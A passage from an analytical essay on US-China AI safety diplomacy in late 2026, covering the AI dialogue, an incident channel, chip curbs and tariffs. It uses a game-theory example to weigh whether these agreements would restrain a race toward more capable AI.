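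It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. MacCarthy had expected technical discussions before the leaders met. But on November 24, five days after the summit, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still listed the next dialogue as due that month. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on November 13, the day after Huang resigned.

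If the AI exchange did not happen, the shocks of November may have done more damage than was apparent from the summit, although a scheduling problem could also explain why it did not take place.

### What stayed separate

| Subject | Position by early December 2026 | Effect of the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed in September, but it is unclear whether the November exchange took place | Both leaders still supported cooperation after the chip curbs and the scandal |
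| Incident channel | Agreed, with no public definition of an incident | No sign that either side has withdrawn |
| Humans in military decisions | A general principle, with no published procedure | Announced days after new chip curbs |
| Limits on frontier development | Absent from the published agreements | Washington wants to preserve its lead |
| Chips and rented computing power | Tighter American controls | Part of the competition |
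| Distillation | American accusations and a Chinese defense | Part of the competition |
| Tariffs | A truce until January 10, 2027, with planned cuts unfinished | Bessent and He handle both tariffs and AI safety |

The remaining items would not stop either country from training a more capable model. In the worked example, they do not change what a country gains by advancing alone. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September, and no Chinese official has publicly offered to hold back either.

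The incident channel could still reduce the danger. Suppose quick warnings stop some accidents from turning into conflicts, and this cuts the expected losses in the worked example by a quarter, from 4 to 3 for one advance and from 6 to 4.5 for two. If the rivals would race anyway, each is better off by 1.5.

But the channel could also make a halt harder to reach, because reducing the danger of racing makes it more tempting. With a frontier stake of 3.5, the game is a stag hunt under the original losses but becomes a prisoner's dilemma under the lower ones, because a state then gains 0.5 by advancing alone. I doubt this is a good reason to oppose the channel, since neither country has stopped and the benefit of avoiding an accidental war is immediate.

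### Leaders' choice or easy agreement

One reading of 2026 is that rivals can separate competition from the shared risks of AI when their leaders want to. Trump and Xi met three times in seven months and kept AI safety on the agenda despite an accusation of industrial copying, new chip restrictions and a spy scandal. China had previously suspended climate and nuclear talks over Taiwan, so the fact that it did not publicly cancel the AI talks gives this reading some support.

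Xi had other reasons to keep the meeting, which weakens this reading. He was hosting the regional summit, and he wanted to preserve a truce in the trade war. China had broken off earlier talks over Taiwan, but Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. The AI dialogue may have survived because it was tied to trade through a summit that both leaders wanted, rather than because it was kept separate.

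The shocks may also have hurt China less than it seemed. Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it could buy under license. MacCarthy argues that Chinese officials do not want to depend on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. A new restriction on chips China is trying to replace is a milder test than it would have been a few years earlier. The curbs on rented computing power may hurt more, but their effects will take time to appear.

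The two governments may instead have separated from their rivalry only those commitments that required them to give up nothing. Chen Xia's prediction in July of "toothless risk management clauses" looks fairly accurate so far. Such clauses can last because, under the enforcement formula from the discussion of linkage, even a small loss from ending the agreement deters a state that gains nothing by cheating. The human-control principle's survival through a week of bad news is therefore little evidence that a halt would last, since each state would have a strong reason to break it.

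I find this second reading more convincing for what the governments have agreed so far, but "nothing" slightly understates what they could give up through the incident channel. Using the channel could be far more damaging than announcing it, because an honest warning would tell a rival that something had gone wrong, and perhaps what a model could do and how its developer had lost control of it. A government would have to send that warning when it was most worried about looking weak.

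Bucknall and colleagues warned that exchanging testing practices could also expose secrets. Abiri suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Shared requirements would slow both countries, and American officials would face a much clearer choice between safety and preserving their lead than in anything they have agreed to so far.

The talks provide no evidence on whether a limit on frontier development would survive a shock, because neither government publicly proposed such a limit. Even the modest agreements are hard to judge, because they may depend on the warm relations between Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which offers little reassurance about what would happen under their successors.

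### The December meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Group of 20 (G20) summit of major economies in Miami. Their main unfinished business is trade, where they still have to agree on tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens when the truce ends on January 10. AI safety may get less attention, and the United States, the host, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

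Soon afterward, Bessent and He might have to manage a trade fight and an AI safety dialogue at the same time if Congress passes the new chip controls and the truce expires without a replacement. China would then have a stronger reason to cancel meetings than it had in November, and it would have no summit of its own to protect.
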